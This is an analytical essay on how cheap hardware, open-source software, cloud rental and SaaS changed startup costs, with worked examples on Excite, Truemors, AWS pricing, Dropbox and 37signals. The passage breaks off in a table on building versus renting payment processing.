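# Whether cloud computing and SaaS reduced the cost of starting software companies, and what AI changes

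## What it costs to start a software company

Founders of software companies spend money before any customer pays. In the 1990s they often had to spend a lot, because launching a website meant buying servers, database software and space in a data centre. During the 2000s and 2010s founders stopped buying most of these things. They used open-source software, which anyone may use and change, usually for free. They rented computing power and storage over the internet and paid by use, which is called cloud computing. For tasks such as payroll they subscribed to software as a service, or SaaS, which its maker runs and customers use online. More recently founders have begun to give some of the work of early employees to AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a browser.

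By 2008, Paul Graham, co-founder of Y Combinator, which invests small sums in very young companies, treated the fall in startup costs as common knowledge. In *Could VC be a Casualty of the Recession?*, Graham (2008) wrote that the cost of starting up had dropped "down into the noise". How accurate that was depends on which costs are counted.

### The bills

A young software company pays for roughly five kinds of thing.

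- Computing, which means servers, storage, network equipment and somewhere to house it all. Mark Suster started a company in 1999 and later became a venture capitalist. Suster (2011), in *Understanding Changes in the Software & Venture Capital Industries*, put the infrastructure at $2.5 million "just to get started", with a year's hosting contract on top of the machines and licences.
- Software licences for operating systems, databases and programming tools, plus yearly maintenance fees. Suster's company later moved to open-source code and paid about a tenth of the usual price, all of it for support.
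- Business functions such as billing, payroll, accounting and legal work. Glenn Kelman, chief executive of the online property broker Redfin, published his company's actual costs in 2007. Redfin paid lawyers $9,406 a month, before the $50,000 or so of legal fees that came with each round of investment, and spent $32,912 a year on accounting. It also paid $14,000 a year to a service that set a price for its stock options, which Kelman had not planned for at all.
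- Staff. Salaries are the obvious part. Redfin also paid $336 a month in rent and $471 in benefits for each employee, $5,700 for each new person's equipment, and payroll tax of 8.5%. For someone on $75,000 that adds about $22,000 in the first year.
- Winning customers, through advertising, publicity and salespeople. Kelman kept this off his list of common costs because it varies so much from one business to another.

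Kelman advised anyone drawing up a budget to start with the staff. Outside marketing, he wrote, "the basis for all cost in Internet software is headcount." To roughly check a year's spending, he doubled the average salary and multiplied by the number of employees. Even in 1999, when computing was expensive, Suster spent another $2.5 million, half of his total, on the people who built, launched and sold the product.

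### Fixed and variable costs, launch and scale

Some costs are fixed, so the company pays the same whether it has ten customers or ten thousand. Others are variable and rise with use. Suppose a startup can buy a set of servers for $60,000 or rent the same capacity at $10 per customer per year. With 100 customers it pays $1,000 a year in rent. With 6,000 customers a single year's rent equals the price of the machines, and with 20,000 customers it pays $200,000 a year. Renting is a bargain for a company that doesn't yet know whether anybody wants its product, and it can be a bad deal for one that does. (A rental contract can be a fixed cost too. Suster had to commit to his for a year, however few visitors came.)

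The cost to launch is the money a company spends until a product is in front of paying customers, and the cost to scale is what it spends afterwards to win and serve many of them. Two founders might spend $20,000 building and launching an invoicing tool that a few dozen small firms sign up for. If each new customer takes $300 of advertising and sales effort, they would need about $3 million more to reach 10,000 customers. A technology that cut their launch cost to nothing would save them less than one per cent of the total.

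Launch costs still matter a great deal to venture capitalists, the professional investors who buy shares in startups, because they invest in rounds. The first round, often called seed funding, gives them enough time to learn something about the company. If the results are bad, they can decline to fund the next round. Economists call this staged financing, and *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) treats each round as an experiment with an option to stop investing.

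Investors spend less to find a successful startup when they can stop funding the others after a first round, and they save more when that round is cheaper. Suppose one of ten startups will succeed, and it needs $5 million in total. Funding all ten in full costs $50 million. If a first round of $1 million each is enough to reveal the winner, the investor spends $10 million on the ten trials and another $4 million on the winner, or $14 million in total. If a first round of $200,000 each is enough, the trials cost $2 million and the winner needs another $4.8 million, for a total of $6.8 million. Real first rounds give much less clear answers, and investors will sometimes drop a company that would have succeeded.

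### How falling costs became common wisdom

Much of the belief in cheap startups goes back to a few sets of figures that founders and investors published between 2005 and 2011.

Joe Kraus co-founded Excite, a 1990s web search company, and later JotSpot, which made wikis for businesses. In his 2005 blog post "It's a great time to be an entrepreneur", reprinted in full in The Jenius's *Entrepreneurial Peak-Time* (2005), he wrote that Excite took $3,000,000 to get from idea to launch, while JotSpot took $100,000. He gave four reasons for the difference. Hardware had become a hundred times cheaper, partly because chips had improved and partly because the free operating system Linux ran on generic machines, whereas Excite had needed proprietary ones from Sun Microsystems. Infrastructure software was free, whereas Excite had once had to buy a compiler from Sun. Freelance sites and email gave small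 firms access to programmers around the world. Search advertising let a company reach a narrow market cheaply and see which adverts worked, whereas Excite had paid for television, radio and print.

Kraus expected more founders, more small investors and more companies that became profitable on their first investment. He repeated the comparison in an interview with InternetNews, where he predicted that venture capitalists would see deals later and pay more for them.

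The thirtyfold fall in cost that Kraus reported happened before cloud computing in the modern sense existed. Amazon began renting out servers in 2006, and JotSpot bought its machines. His figures are evidence that cheap hardware and open-source code lowered costs. They don't show that the cloud did, though some people cite them for that.

Kraus's two figures also compare very different products, and he had become a more experienced founder in between. He did not break either sum down, so it is unclear how much of it was wages, or whether the founders drew any. Some people also launched cheaply in Excite's day. Graham (2005) recalled that when he started a web company in 1995, its three biggest expenses were $5,000 for server software, $3,000 for a server and about $30,000 for a public relations firm. Those expenses total about $38,000, against Excite's $3 million at roughly the same time.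 The gap between these two mid-1990s companies was at least as wide as the gap Kraus found across a decade, which suggests that a good part of his thirtyfold difference came from what Excite was trying to build.

In *Why Software Is Eating the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2011) wrote that a Loudcloud customer paid about $150,000 a month to run a basic internet application in 2000, and that the same application cost about $1,500 a month in Amazon's cloud in 2011. Loudcloud was an early hosting business that Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's partner in his venture firm, had run. Andreessen did not describe the application or say what service came with each bill. Part of the hundredfold drop also reflects eleven years of better hardware. If the price of computing power halves every two years, a common rule of thumb, it falls about 45-fold over that period, even without a switch to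 rented servers.

Hosting is only one of several costs. In the same essay, Andreessen complained about hiring. He wrote that every company he worked with was "absolutely starved for talent" and that good engineers and salespeople in Silicon Valley could get dozens of highly paid offers. He had invested in many of the companies he praised, including Facebook and Twitter, and was arguing that they were not a bubble.

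Guy Kawasaki's account is the most detailed. Kawasaki had made his name marketing the Macintosh at Apple and was running a venture fund when, in 2007, he launched Truemors, a site where anyone could post rumours and news. Steven (2007), in *Quickfire business creation…*, copied out his list of expenses:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Software development, by an outside firm | $4,500.00 |
| Legal fees | $4,824.14 |
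| 55 domain names | $1,115.05 |
| Logo | $399.00 |
| Total that Kawasaki reported | $12,107.09 |

The four items add up to $10,838.19, and Steven's copy doesn't list the rest. *$4,824.13 for Legal Fees* (Kawasaki, 2007) explains that the legal fees paid for a trademark, terms of use, and advice on matters such as copyright and liability. The site went live seven and a half weeks after Kawasaki registered its name. He wrote that trying a stupid idea had cost $5 million in the dot-com years.

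Kawasaki spent nothing on marketing. MasterMaq's *Guy Kawasaki and Truemors* (2007) rejected the $12,000 figure for this reason, arguing that the technology news site TechCrunch had written about Truemors three times before it opened because of who he was. Kawasaki more or less agreed. In *The Truth About Truemors* (Kooser, 2007), he said that other founders could not expect to get away with no marketing budget, and that they should be able to do the job for $50,000 to $100,000. He also acknowledged that his suppliers had a reason to work well, fast and cheaply for him, since his recommendation could bring them a lot of business.

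The budget also leaves out the time of Kawasaki and his co-founder, Will Mayall. Kawasaki told Kooser that he often spent three hours at a stretch looking for material for the site. If both founders had worked full time for the seven and a half weeks, at salaries of $100,000 each, their labour would have cost about $29,000, more than twice the published budget. They may well have worked less. But with paid marketing and reasonable pay for the founders' hours, an unknown founder's version of Truemors would have cost something like $100,000, which is still very cheap by the standards of 1999.

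Nearly all of these accounts leave out founders' unpaid time, and some of the people who gave them saw working unpaid as an advantage. Graham argued in 2005 that one programmer who founds a company is more than ten times cheaper than ten employees, partly because the founder "can pay himself nothing". Earlier that year, in *Hiring is Obsolete*, Graham (2005) had named food and rent as the main cost of a web startup. This is a fair description of what the founder spends, but it leaves out the salary the founder gives up. Two engineers who could each earn $120,000 elsewhere and who spend a year on a product forgo $240,000 that appears in no budget. Companies that do pay their founders from the start have much higher initial costs, as Sijbrandij (2023) points out in *Founder-compensated startups are default dead*. The need to work unpaid also affects who can start a company. Graham's own example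 was that failing at 22 does a person little harm, while failing at 40 with a family to support could be serious.

### Three claims that people run together

"It got cheaper to start a company" can mean that the first product got cheaper, that the whole path to an established business got cheaper, or that the work needs fewer people. Kraus, Andreessen and Kawasaki were mostly talking about the first product. Their evidence that it got cheaper is hard to dispute, but their exact figures for how many times cheaper are unreliable.

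In *Startups are cheaper to build, but more expensive to grow*, the investor Andrew Chen argued that the whole process of building and growing a company had not become cheaper. He accepted every item on the usual list of savings but pointed to salaries and to the rising price of advertising as more companies competed for the same customers. The median seed round went from $272,000 in 2010 to $750,000 in 2016. This is weaker evidence of rising costs than it looks, because companies may raise more than they need when investors have plenty of money to place, and Chen himself described venture capital as plentiful for companies that were growing well. Still, nothing in the launch budgets of Kraus or Kawasaki contradicts him. According to SKMurphy's *Guy Kawasaki on Truemors Origin Story*, Kawasaki told an audience in 2007 that investors by then mostly funded "acceleration", not development. In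 other words, founders were covering the small early costs themselves, and investors were mostly paying for the more expensive growth that followed.

The claim that starting a software company takes fewer people rests on better programming tools. Graham thought that one or two people using newer languages such as Python or Ruby could do what had taken ten in C++. The Ruby on Rails blog's *Rails is one of those economy changing tools* (2005) quoted a developer who wanted to add web frameworks, which provide ready-made code for building websites, to Kraus's list because they let one person or a tiny team launch a service. Rails is such a framework, so the blog had a product to promote. A smaller team does not save money in proportion if its members earn more. Ten programmers at $60,000 cost $600,000 a year and two at $150,000 cost $300,000, so in that case a fivefold cut in staff only halves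 the bill. A company can also launch with two people and later need two hundred to sell and support its product. AI agents bear most directly on this claim because they replace labour.

Most of the stronger studies use difference-in-differences, because a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of a new technology from everything else that changed in the same years. The method compares the change in a group that the technology affected with the change over the same period in a group that it did not. If first rounds for web startups fall from $5 million to $4 million while first rounds for medical-device startups rise from $5 million to $5.5 million, the estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, a fall of $1.5 million. Ewens and colleagues apply the method to Amazon's 2006 cloud launch. It works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without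 the technology, which nobody can observe directly. Anything else that affected only web startups at about the same time, such as Facebook opening its site to outside developers in 2007, could distort the estimate.

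## Renting servers instead of buying them

Before 2006, a founder who hoped for a lot of visitors had to pay for the servers before the visitors came. In August 2006, Jeff Barr of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, described the problem in *Amazon EC2 Beta*, the blog post that announced AWS's server rental. A company that bought too many servers left some idle, while one that bought too few risked turning away thousands of people with a "site too busy" message on the day a popular site linked to it.

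Suppose two founders think they will need 20 servers if their product catches on and two if it doesn't, and they give it a one in ten chance. The average, 3.8 servers, doesn't help them decide how many to buy. If they buy 20, there is a 90% chance that 18 will sit idle, but if they buy only two, the site will break down if the product catches on. Adding servers would also take time, because businesses were used to ordering hardware months ahead, according to FinOps Weekly's *The Cloud's New Normal*.

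Companies rented time on shared mainframes from the 1950s to the 1980s, and by 2000 hosting firms were leasing whole servers, usually on contracts like the one that committed Suster for a year. Amazon's offer differed mainly in requiring little commitment from the customer.

### What Amazon sold in 2006

Amazon started with storage. Amazon's *S3 Provides Application Programming Interface for Highly Scalable Reliable, Low-Latency Storage* (2006) announced the Simple Storage Service, or S3, on 14 March at $0.15 per gigabyte a month, plus $0.20 for each gigabyte transferred, with no minimum fee. A photo site that kept 100 gigabytes of pictures and served 500 gigabytes of downloads in a month would have paid $15 for storage and $100 for traffic. One early customer, a Berkeley team with 60 million images of dust samples to show to volunteers, expected to need the space for only a few months. Another,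 a maker of film storyboarding software, said it would otherwise have had to build its own system, including redundant hardware, filtered power lines and round-the-clock monitoring.

The Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2) followed in August at 10 cents an hour for each machine. The machines were virtual, meaning that software divided a physical computer into several parts that each behaved like a separate computer with its own operating system. The customer prepared a disk image containing the operating system and programs, stored it in S3 and sent Amazon a request to start one or more copies. The machines came online within minutes, and Amazon charged for each until the customer shut it down. Each had roughly the power of a single 1.7 GHz Xeon processor, with 1.75 gigabytes of memory and 160 gigabytes of disk.

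Barr quoted a customer who processed brain scans on 15 to 20 machines, but only for a couple of hours every few weeks. At launch prices, 20 machines for two hours cost $4.

### The rent-or-buy sum

Suppose the two founders can buy a server for $3,000. Renting one at $0.10 an hour and running it all the time costs about $73 a month, since a month has about 730 hours. Boutelle (2006), in *Utility Computing is here*, got $72 by counting 30 days, and noted that bandwidth was extra.

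| Time since launch | Buy 20 servers | Rent 2 machines | Rent 20 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 6 months | $60,000 | $876 | $8,760 |
| 41 months | $60,000 | $5,986 | $59,860 |
| 60 months | $60,000 | $8,760 | $87,600 |

If the product fails after six months, a company that rented has lost less than $900, while one that bought is left with 20 used servers. If the product succeeds and needs all 20 machines from the start, the total rent exceeds the purchase price after about 41 months.

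The rental price is Amazon's, but the $3,000 server price is an assumption. A $3,000 server in 2006 was probably much more powerful than one of Amazon's small virtual machines. If it did the work of two, the founders could buy ten servers instead of 20, and the total rent for the virtual machines would equal the purchase price in under 21 months.

The table also leaves out the owner's running costs, which are electricity, data-centre space, a network connection, repairs and the time of whoever maintains the servers. If these come to $50 a month for each server, owning 20 costs $1,000 a month on top of the $60,000. The monthly saving over renting is then only $460, so buying takes 130 months to break even, and few companies keep a server that long. Under plausible assumptions about overheads, buying could break even in less than two years or never.

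A cautious founder also had a third choice, which was to buy two servers for $6,000. Against that, renting for six months saves about $5,100, which is welcome but wouldn't decide whether most companies get started. The larger benefit is that the renters can go from two machines to 20 in an afternoon, and back again if the visitors leave. They get the cheap failure without giving up the chance of a big success. (How much this changed the size of first funding rounds is a separate question, and economists have measured it.)

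Whether renting saves money depends on how many hours a machine runs as well as on its price. At Amazon's launch rate, $3,000 bought 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years of continuous use. A company that switched its machine off from seven in the evening to seven in the morning, as one customer in Barr's post proposed, could rent it for almost seven years with the same money. For AI work, Uptime Institute's *Cloud AI price cuts challenge dedicated deployments* (2025) put the break-even at an average use of 33% of capacity, above which dedicated machines are cheaper than cloud ones.

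### Free credits

Many startups don't pay for their rented servers at first. Amazon, Google and Microsoft give young companies credits that offset their monthly bills until the credits run out or expire, commonly after a year or two. Anyone can get a small amount. Large awards, which can reach $100,000 or more, usually go to startups backed by a recognised investor or accelerator.

Cloud credits can eliminate the computing bill at launch for founders who qualify. But they don't reduce the cost of the computing itself, so a launch budget with no server spending may just mean that Amazon paid. Credits also favour founders who already have backers.

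Providers benefit from giving startups free credits. A startup that gets a year of free service will write its software around that provider's databases, storage and security settings, and moving later means rewriting some of it. Free computing also hides waste. A company that uses $5,000 of computing a month against a $60,000 credit pays nothing for a year and then, at the same usage, owes $60,000 a year for a system that nobody had any reason to make efficient. Some companies will have found customers by then, but the others will lose their credits at about the time they run out of money.

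### How the prices moved

Cloud prices are hard to track because the product keeps changing. EC2 had one type of machine in 2006 and has more than 1,200 now, according to AWS's *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2* (2026). If Amazon replaces a machine with one twice as fast at the same hourly rate, the posted price stays the same, but the customer pays half as much for the same amount of computing.

Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2021), in *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, built an index that corrects for this. The three economists recovered Amazon's old price lists from the Internet Archive, starting in 2009, and for each pair of neighbouring quarters they fitted an equation of this form:

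ln(price) = constant + b₁ × ln(processor power) + b₂ × ln(memory) + b₃ × ln(disk) + other features + d × (1 if the later quarter, 0 if the earlier)

The b terms capture how much more customers pay for a better machine, and d is the remaining change in price, for a machine of the same quality. Chaining the quarterly changes together gives the index. Storage prices needed no such equation, because a terabyte is the same amount of storage in every quarter, and were simply followed over time.

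| Amazon product | Average yearly fall, whole period to 2016 | To end of 2013 | 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing (EC2), from 2009 | 6.9% | 5.1% | 10.5% |
| Databases, from 2010 | 11.6% | 3.3% | 22.6% |
| Storage (S3), from 2009 | 17.3% | 12.1% | 25.1% |

Computing prices did not change in most quarters. The largest drop, 28%, came in the first quarter of 2014, when Amazon replaced most of its machine types with better ones at similar posted prices. Microsoft and Google started posting their own cloud prices that year, and Byrne and colleagues suspect that Amazon was partly responding to them.

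The index covers only the prices Amazon charges customers who make no commitment, so customers who moved to discounted long-term plans during those years probably saw their costs fall faster than the index shows. It also counts a machine type that hardly anyone rented as much as a popular one, because Amazon doesn't publish sales by product.

Even so, 7% a year is slow compared with the usual rule of thumb of halving every two years, which would mean a fall of about 29% a year. Founders who started in 2016 paid roughly half what their predecessors had paid in 2009 for the same machine. That saving helped, but it was far smaller than the hundredfold drop that Andreessen described for the decade before. From about 2009 onwards, then, the cloud's main benefit to a new company was the small commitment, which it had already offered in 2006.

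The decade after 2015 looks similar. *Cloudspecs*, by Steinert, Kuschewski and Leis, ran the same benchmarks on successive generations of Amazon's machines and found that computing per dollar rose two- to threefold in ten years. Much of the gain at the top of that range came from processors that Amazon designed itself. Amazon has not cut the no-commitment price of any existing machine since 2018, so customers get the improvement only if they move to newer types. Companies that bought servers also faced a slower chip industry. At list prices, the performance per dollar of AMD's server processors improved by only about 1.7 times between 2017 and 2025, so the slow gains can't simply be blamed on Amazon's profit margins. Network capacity per dollar improved about tenfold.

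Storage prices fell further, then levelled off after 2016. AWS said in March 2026 that it charged slightly over 2 cents per gigabyte, about 85% below the launch price. The current starting rate of $0.023 dates from December 2016, according to FinOps Weekly.

Some cloud prices rose in 2026 because makers of AI systems were buying so much memory that its price went up for everyone. The French provider OVHcloud had already added 2–6% to the price of cloud services that customers had set up between 2021 and 2025 (Telecompaper, *OVHcloud announces new price rises on surge in memory costs*). In August it announced increases of up to 87% (Sayer, 2026, *Grand prix*). The latest increases apply mainly to new orders, which puts new companies at a disadvantage.

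Amazon's price increases have been narrower. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reports that in January Amazon raised the hourly price of one type of reserved AI machine from $34.61 to $39.80. The Next Web's *AWS raises GPU prices 20% as the memory crunch bites* describes a second increase, of about 20%, from July. Both apply to companies that book AI chips in advance, and the Miami Herald noted that the July change was not a general increase across Amazon's products. Neither would have raised the bill of a startup running an ordinary web application.

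### When renting costs more

Dropbox, the standard example of a company that outgrew the cloud, began in 2007 as a file-storage service on Amazon's machines. In Sequoia Capital's *Drew and Arash moved file sharing to the cloud*, co-founder Drew Houston says the founders had heard stories of people hauling servers around in their cars. By renting, they avoided that and "just had a slightly bigger check to write each month."

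By 2015 Dropbox was paying a very large bill for rented servers, and it started moving most of its users' files to machines it had designed, in data centres that it leased. It reported the results in its *S-1* (2018), the document that a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. According to GeekWire's report on the filing, Dropbox paid its outside provider $92.5 million less in 2016 and spent $53 million more on the data centres it ran itself, for a net saving of $39.5 million. Costs fell by another $35.1 million in 2017.

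Dropbox saved about $114 million over 2016 and 2017 compared with its 2015 spending. The figure people usually give, $74.6 million, is the sum of the two annual declines, so it measures only how much lower the 2017 bill was than the 2015 one.

According to Data Center Knowledge, a significant part of that saving came from deleting the files of people who had been inactive for years and didn't answer Dropbox's emails, rather than from leaving Amazon. The move also required money up front. Dropbox's total capital spending, which covered more than this project, rose from $78.7 million in 2015 to $115.2 million in 2016, then fell to $25.3 million. A company in its first years could not have raised that much to save on storage, and would have had little to save.

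37signals, which makes the project-management tool Basecamp and the email service HEY, is much smaller and has been more public about its figures. It moved seven applications off Amazon's cloud by the summer of 2023. Its co-owner, David Heinemeier Hansson, created Ruby on Rails and campaigns against the cloud. Hansson (2024), in *Our cloud-exit savings will now top ten million over five years*, says the move cut the yearly bill from $3.2 million to $1.3 million. The company spent $600,000 to $800,000 on servers, according to the press report reproduced in the University of Texas' *Back from the cloud*. Saving $1.9 million a year, it earned back the higher figure in about five months.

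That is a far quicker payback than anything in the 2006 example. One reason is that 37signals already leased data centre space, and the new machines fitted into its existing racks and power supply, so it could leave out most of the overheads that pushed the break-even point back to 130 months. The old bill probably also included managed services such as databases, whose price covers upkeep as well as the machine. The company turned to storage later. *It's five grand a day to miss our S3 exit* (Hansson, 2025) put the S3 bill at just under $1.5 million a year and described the 18 petabytes of storage that the company had bought to replace it.

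Investors care about these bills because they value mature software companies largely on their profits. If a firm with $100 million in revenue halved its $10 million cloud bill, it would add $5 million to its annual profit, which a buyer paying 20 times profit would value at $100 million. Working from 37signals' plans, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2022) estimated that running its own servers could raise a software company's net margin by 12% and the return on its sales spending by 11%. He published this a week after Hansson explained the decision to leave, when the savings were still a forecast, and 37signals is an unusual company to generalise from.

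Companies that stay in the cloud can reasonably argue that the bill also pays for work their own staff would otherwise do. The 20 rented machines cost $17,520 a year. If owning them took a tenth of the time of an engineer who costs the company $150,000 a year, that time alone would cost $15,000, nearly as much as the rent. This makes renting the better choice for a small company. The argument is not decisive at 37signals' size, since $1.9 million a year would pay for twelve such engineers. Leaving the cloud still took work, though. Basecamp's list of its posts on the move includes several about Kamal, a tool the company wrote to deploy its applications, and a five-year savings figure doesn't include the value of what those programmers would have built instead.

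The other half of the reply is flexibility, and its value depends on how much demand varies. Hansson complained of paying "an at times almost absurd premium" for protection against swings in usage. 37signals had little use for that protection because it sells subscriptions to a steady base of customers. Dropbox had little use for it either, because most of its business was storing files, and the amount stored rarely drops overnight. A company in its first year can't know whether it will need the protection. Big customers also tend to sign long contracts to get lower prices, which gives up much of the flexibility they were paying extra for. 37signals got its price for S3 only by signing a four-year contract, and when it left the cloud it had to wait until the end of 2023 for other commitments to run out.

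Some large customers could also cut their bills without buying servers, by renting from a smaller provider. Steinert and colleagues found that smaller providers charge up to five times less than Amazon, Microsoft and Google for ordinary virtual machines. Part of the apparent cost of renting is therefore due to the higher prices these three companies charge. But a company that moves to a cheaper host may lose the managed services that allowed it to employ fewer people.

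Renters in late 2026 also have less of the flexibility that Barr promised in 2006. According to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers had already taken most of the large blocks of capacity that AWS sells by commitment through 2027. Amazon still reserves some machines for hourly rental, but engineers discussing his remarks said they had trouble getting even ordinary EC2 machines on demand and that other providers were short of capacity too.

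## Open-source code and business software by subscription

A founder who rented a machine from Amazon in 2006 had to supply the operating system and every program that ran on it. Suppose 20 rented machines had each run a copy of Microsoft's database program, SQL Server, at its 2000 list price of $4,999 per processor. The licences would have cost about $100,000, for machines that together rented for $2 an hour. Hourly rental suited small companies partly because they could get the software they needed for nothing. (Amazon began renting out machines with Microsoft's software in the hourly price in 2008.)

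### The free stack

Many web startups of the early 2000s ran on four free programs, which programmers called LAMP after their initials. Linux replaced operating systems such as Sun's Solaris and Microsoft's Windows. Apache, which sends pages to visitors' browsers, saved startups from buying the kind of web server software that Graham had paid for in 1995. MySQL is a database, which stores a site's customer records, orders and passwords. PHP is a language for writing pages that change from one visitor to the next. Companies such as Allaire sold commercial tools for the same job.

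The database was the expensive purchase. Directions on Microsoft (2000) listed what Microsoft charged companies that used SQL Server on public websites, and eWeek's *New Pricing With Oracle9i* reported the prices of the version Oracle launched in 2001.

| Database | List price per processor | Cost for a two-processor server |
|---|---|---|
| SQL Server 2000, standard | $4,999 | $9,998 |
| SQL Server 2000, enterprise | $19,999 | $39,998 |
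| Oracle9i, standard | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Oracle9i, enterprise | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| MySQL | $0 | $0 |

Database licences could cost more than the server they ran on. A contributor to SQLTeam's *New SQL Server 2000 Pricing Announced (OUCH!)* calculated that upgrading a two-processor server worth $10,000 would take $40,000 of licences. That server needed the enterprise edition because it processed a data warehouse, whereas a startup with a simple website could have used the standard edition.

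Commercial prices for small customers then fell. Redmond Channel Partner's *Oracle Slashes Prices of Entry-Level Database* (2004) quotes an Oracle vice president saying that a new entry-level edition was 67% cheaper than the $15,000 standard one, or about $5,000 per processor. By then a startup that chose MySQL instead saved roughly $10,000 on a two-processor server. That was useful money for two founders without investors, but it would have paid one engineer for only about a month.

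Web frameworks such as Ruby on Rails and Django followed in the mid-2000s. They mostly replaced code that a startup's own programmers would have written, for logins, forms and reading from the database, so they saved more on wages than on licences. GitHub, which opened in 2008, lets programmers store code, record every change and propose changes to one another's projects. Small teams no longer had to run their own server for this, and they could search millions of other people's projects for code to reuse. Most of those projects are of little use to anyone else. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, count about 125 million projects on GitHub, of which 10.32 million have ever received a star, which users give to projects they like. Of 13.4 million JavaScript projects, fewer than 400,000 have ever been used as a component of another project.

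### What it would cost to write the code again

The best-known estimate of what open-source code is worth comes from Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School, in a 2024 working paper that the Linux Foundation sponsored. They estimated what it would cost to replace the code, since nobody pays for it and they had no price to multiply by a quantity.

Wladawsky-Berger (2024), in *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software*, describes how researchers estimated the cost of writing widely used open-source code. To find out which code companies use, they combined data from firms that scan commercial software for third-party components, covering tens of thousands of companies, with scans of nearly nine million websites. For each package, they counted the lines of code, estimated the hours needed to write them, and priced those hours at worldwide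 wages. By this method, writing all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion, with a range of $1.2 billion to $6.2 billion depending on the assumptions.

They then multiplied the cost of each package by the number of companies using it, as if every company had to write its own copy. This gave $8.8 trillion, with a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. The world spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, so they concluded that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. Both estimates leave out operating systems, according to The Decoder's *Study: Open source and nearly 3,000 developers…*, so they don't count Linux.

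The second figure, $8.8 trillion, is about 2,100 times the first because it assumes that companies would write the same code over and over. Chad Whitacre, who then worked at the software company Sentry, objected that they would buy it instead. His *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* (2024) points to an appendix where the three economists tried that assumption. If one firm rebuilt the code and sold it to everyone, the total came to $177 million. Whitacre's objection to the $8.8 trillion is a good one, but $177 million is also hard to accept as a market price, since the seller would need more than 23 years of such sales to recover the $4.15 billion it spent writing the code.

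Free code saves a startup at most the price of the software it would otherwise have bought, which can be far less than the cost of rewriting the code. If a database took 50 programmers two years to write, at $100,000 a year each, rewriting it would cost $10 million, which no startup would consider. Without MySQL, the startup would have bought SQL Server for $9,998 or managed without a database, so MySQL saved it at most $9,998. If MySQL took two more weeks of work than SQL Server would have, from an engineer who costs the company $150,000 a year, the saving falls to about $4,200.

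The $8.8 trillion also covers every company that uses the code, and most of them are not startups. A startup may not keep what it saves, because its competitors get the same code for free and some of the saving probably reaches customers over time as lower prices. But a replacement cost leaves out companies that would never have existed if their founders had needed $10,000 for a licence before they could try an idea.

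### Countries that write more free code

*Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship* (Wright, Nagle and Greenstein, 2023) examines whether countries whose programmers contributed more to open-source projects went on to produce more new technology companies.

The fuller account in Wright's doctoral dissertation covers 207 countries from 2000 to 2016. The three economists measured open-source activity by commits, the changes that programmers save to projects on GitHub, and took the number of new companies from Crunchbase, a database of startups. They compared the number of new companies in each country with its commits the year before, controlling for population, income per head, internet use and education. A 1% increase in commits was associated with about 0.2% more new IT companies.

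That could happen simply because countries with many startups also have many programmers. So the economists looked for events that should make people write more open-source code without otherwise affecting how many companies they start. They used economic slowdowns in countries with skilled workforces, where programmers may have more spare time, and government policies that favoured open-source software. Using only the variation in commits that these events predicted, they found a stronger link, of about 0.4%.

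These events probably also affected startups in ways unrelated to open-source code. Engineers who lose their jobs in a slowdown may start companies as well as write open-source code, and some governments adopted open-source policies to develop their local IT industry. The economists wrote that none of their instruments was a "silver bullet", and they claim only that they cannot reject a causal explanation.

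The dissertation also overstates the effect in one example, where 1% more commits brings five to ten more IT companies per country the next year. The average country had about 24 new IT companies a year, so a 0.4% increase is only about a tenth of a company. Five to ten more companies would take roughly a doubling of commits.

The link was consistently stronger in countries with better-educated workforces. Free code seems to help people who already know how to program, but it can't make up for a shortage of programmers.

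Commits measure who writes open-source code, though, and a startup can save money by using MySQL without contributing to it. Studies of individual companies suggest that contributing benefits them in other ways. *Contributing to Growth* matched GitHub accounts to venture-backed software firms around the world and found that firms that contributed more also grew more. Its data pointed to influence over the direction of the code, attention from investors and acquirers, and contact with clients as the reasons, rather than cheaper software production. *Open Source Innovation by Software Startup Firms* (2025) found that US startups active on GitHub were more likely to be acquired or go public, especially if they also held patents.

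Code that is free to download can still be expensive if using it leads to a lawsuit. In the mid-2000s IBM reduced that risk by promising not to enforce its patents against open-source developers. *Opening Up Intellectual Property Strategy* found that startups then launched more open-source products.

None of these studies measures how much less a founder spent before launch. The price lists are better evidence of that, and they show a saving of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars per server. Free code spread in the same years as the cloud, so it could also explain any fall in the size of first funding rounds.

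### Renting the payments department

Even with free code and rented servers, a founder still had to bill customers, pay staff and keep accounts. SaaS companies took over much of this work. Some sell finished programs, such as Xero for accounts or Gusto for payroll. Others sell functions that a customer's own software can call over the internet through an application programming interface, or API. For example, a program can send text messages through Twilio, which charges for each one. Heroku did something similar for hosting, running customers' code so that they didn't have to manage servers.

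Card payments are the clearest example of what a founder can avoid building. A company that handles card payments itself first needs a contract with a bank that will accept them on its behalf, and usually another with a processor that passes transactions to Visa and Mastercard. It must write software to charge cards, issue refunds, retry failed payments and handle disputed charges. If card numbers pass through its servers, it must also follow the card industry's security standard, which has more than 200 requirements, including rules on encryption and on who may enter the server room.

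A company that rents payment processing puts a provider's payment form on its site. The card number goes straight from the customer's browser to the provider, so most card security rules don't apply to the company. The company pays the provider a fee on each sale. Stripe's standard US rate was 2.9% plus 30 cents for most of its history, or $1.75 on a $50 sale.

Most of that fee goes to the customer's bank and the card network, and a company that builds its own system still has to pay them. Suppose it cuts its cost to 2.2% plus 10 cents, or $1.20 on a $50 sale. Suppose also that two engineers take six months to build the system, at a cost of $150,000, and that maintenance and security checks cost $100,000 a year.

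| Sales a year, at $50 each | Yearly cost with a provider | Yearly cost of own system, after building it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,750 | $101,200 |
| 20,000 | $35,000 | $124,000 |
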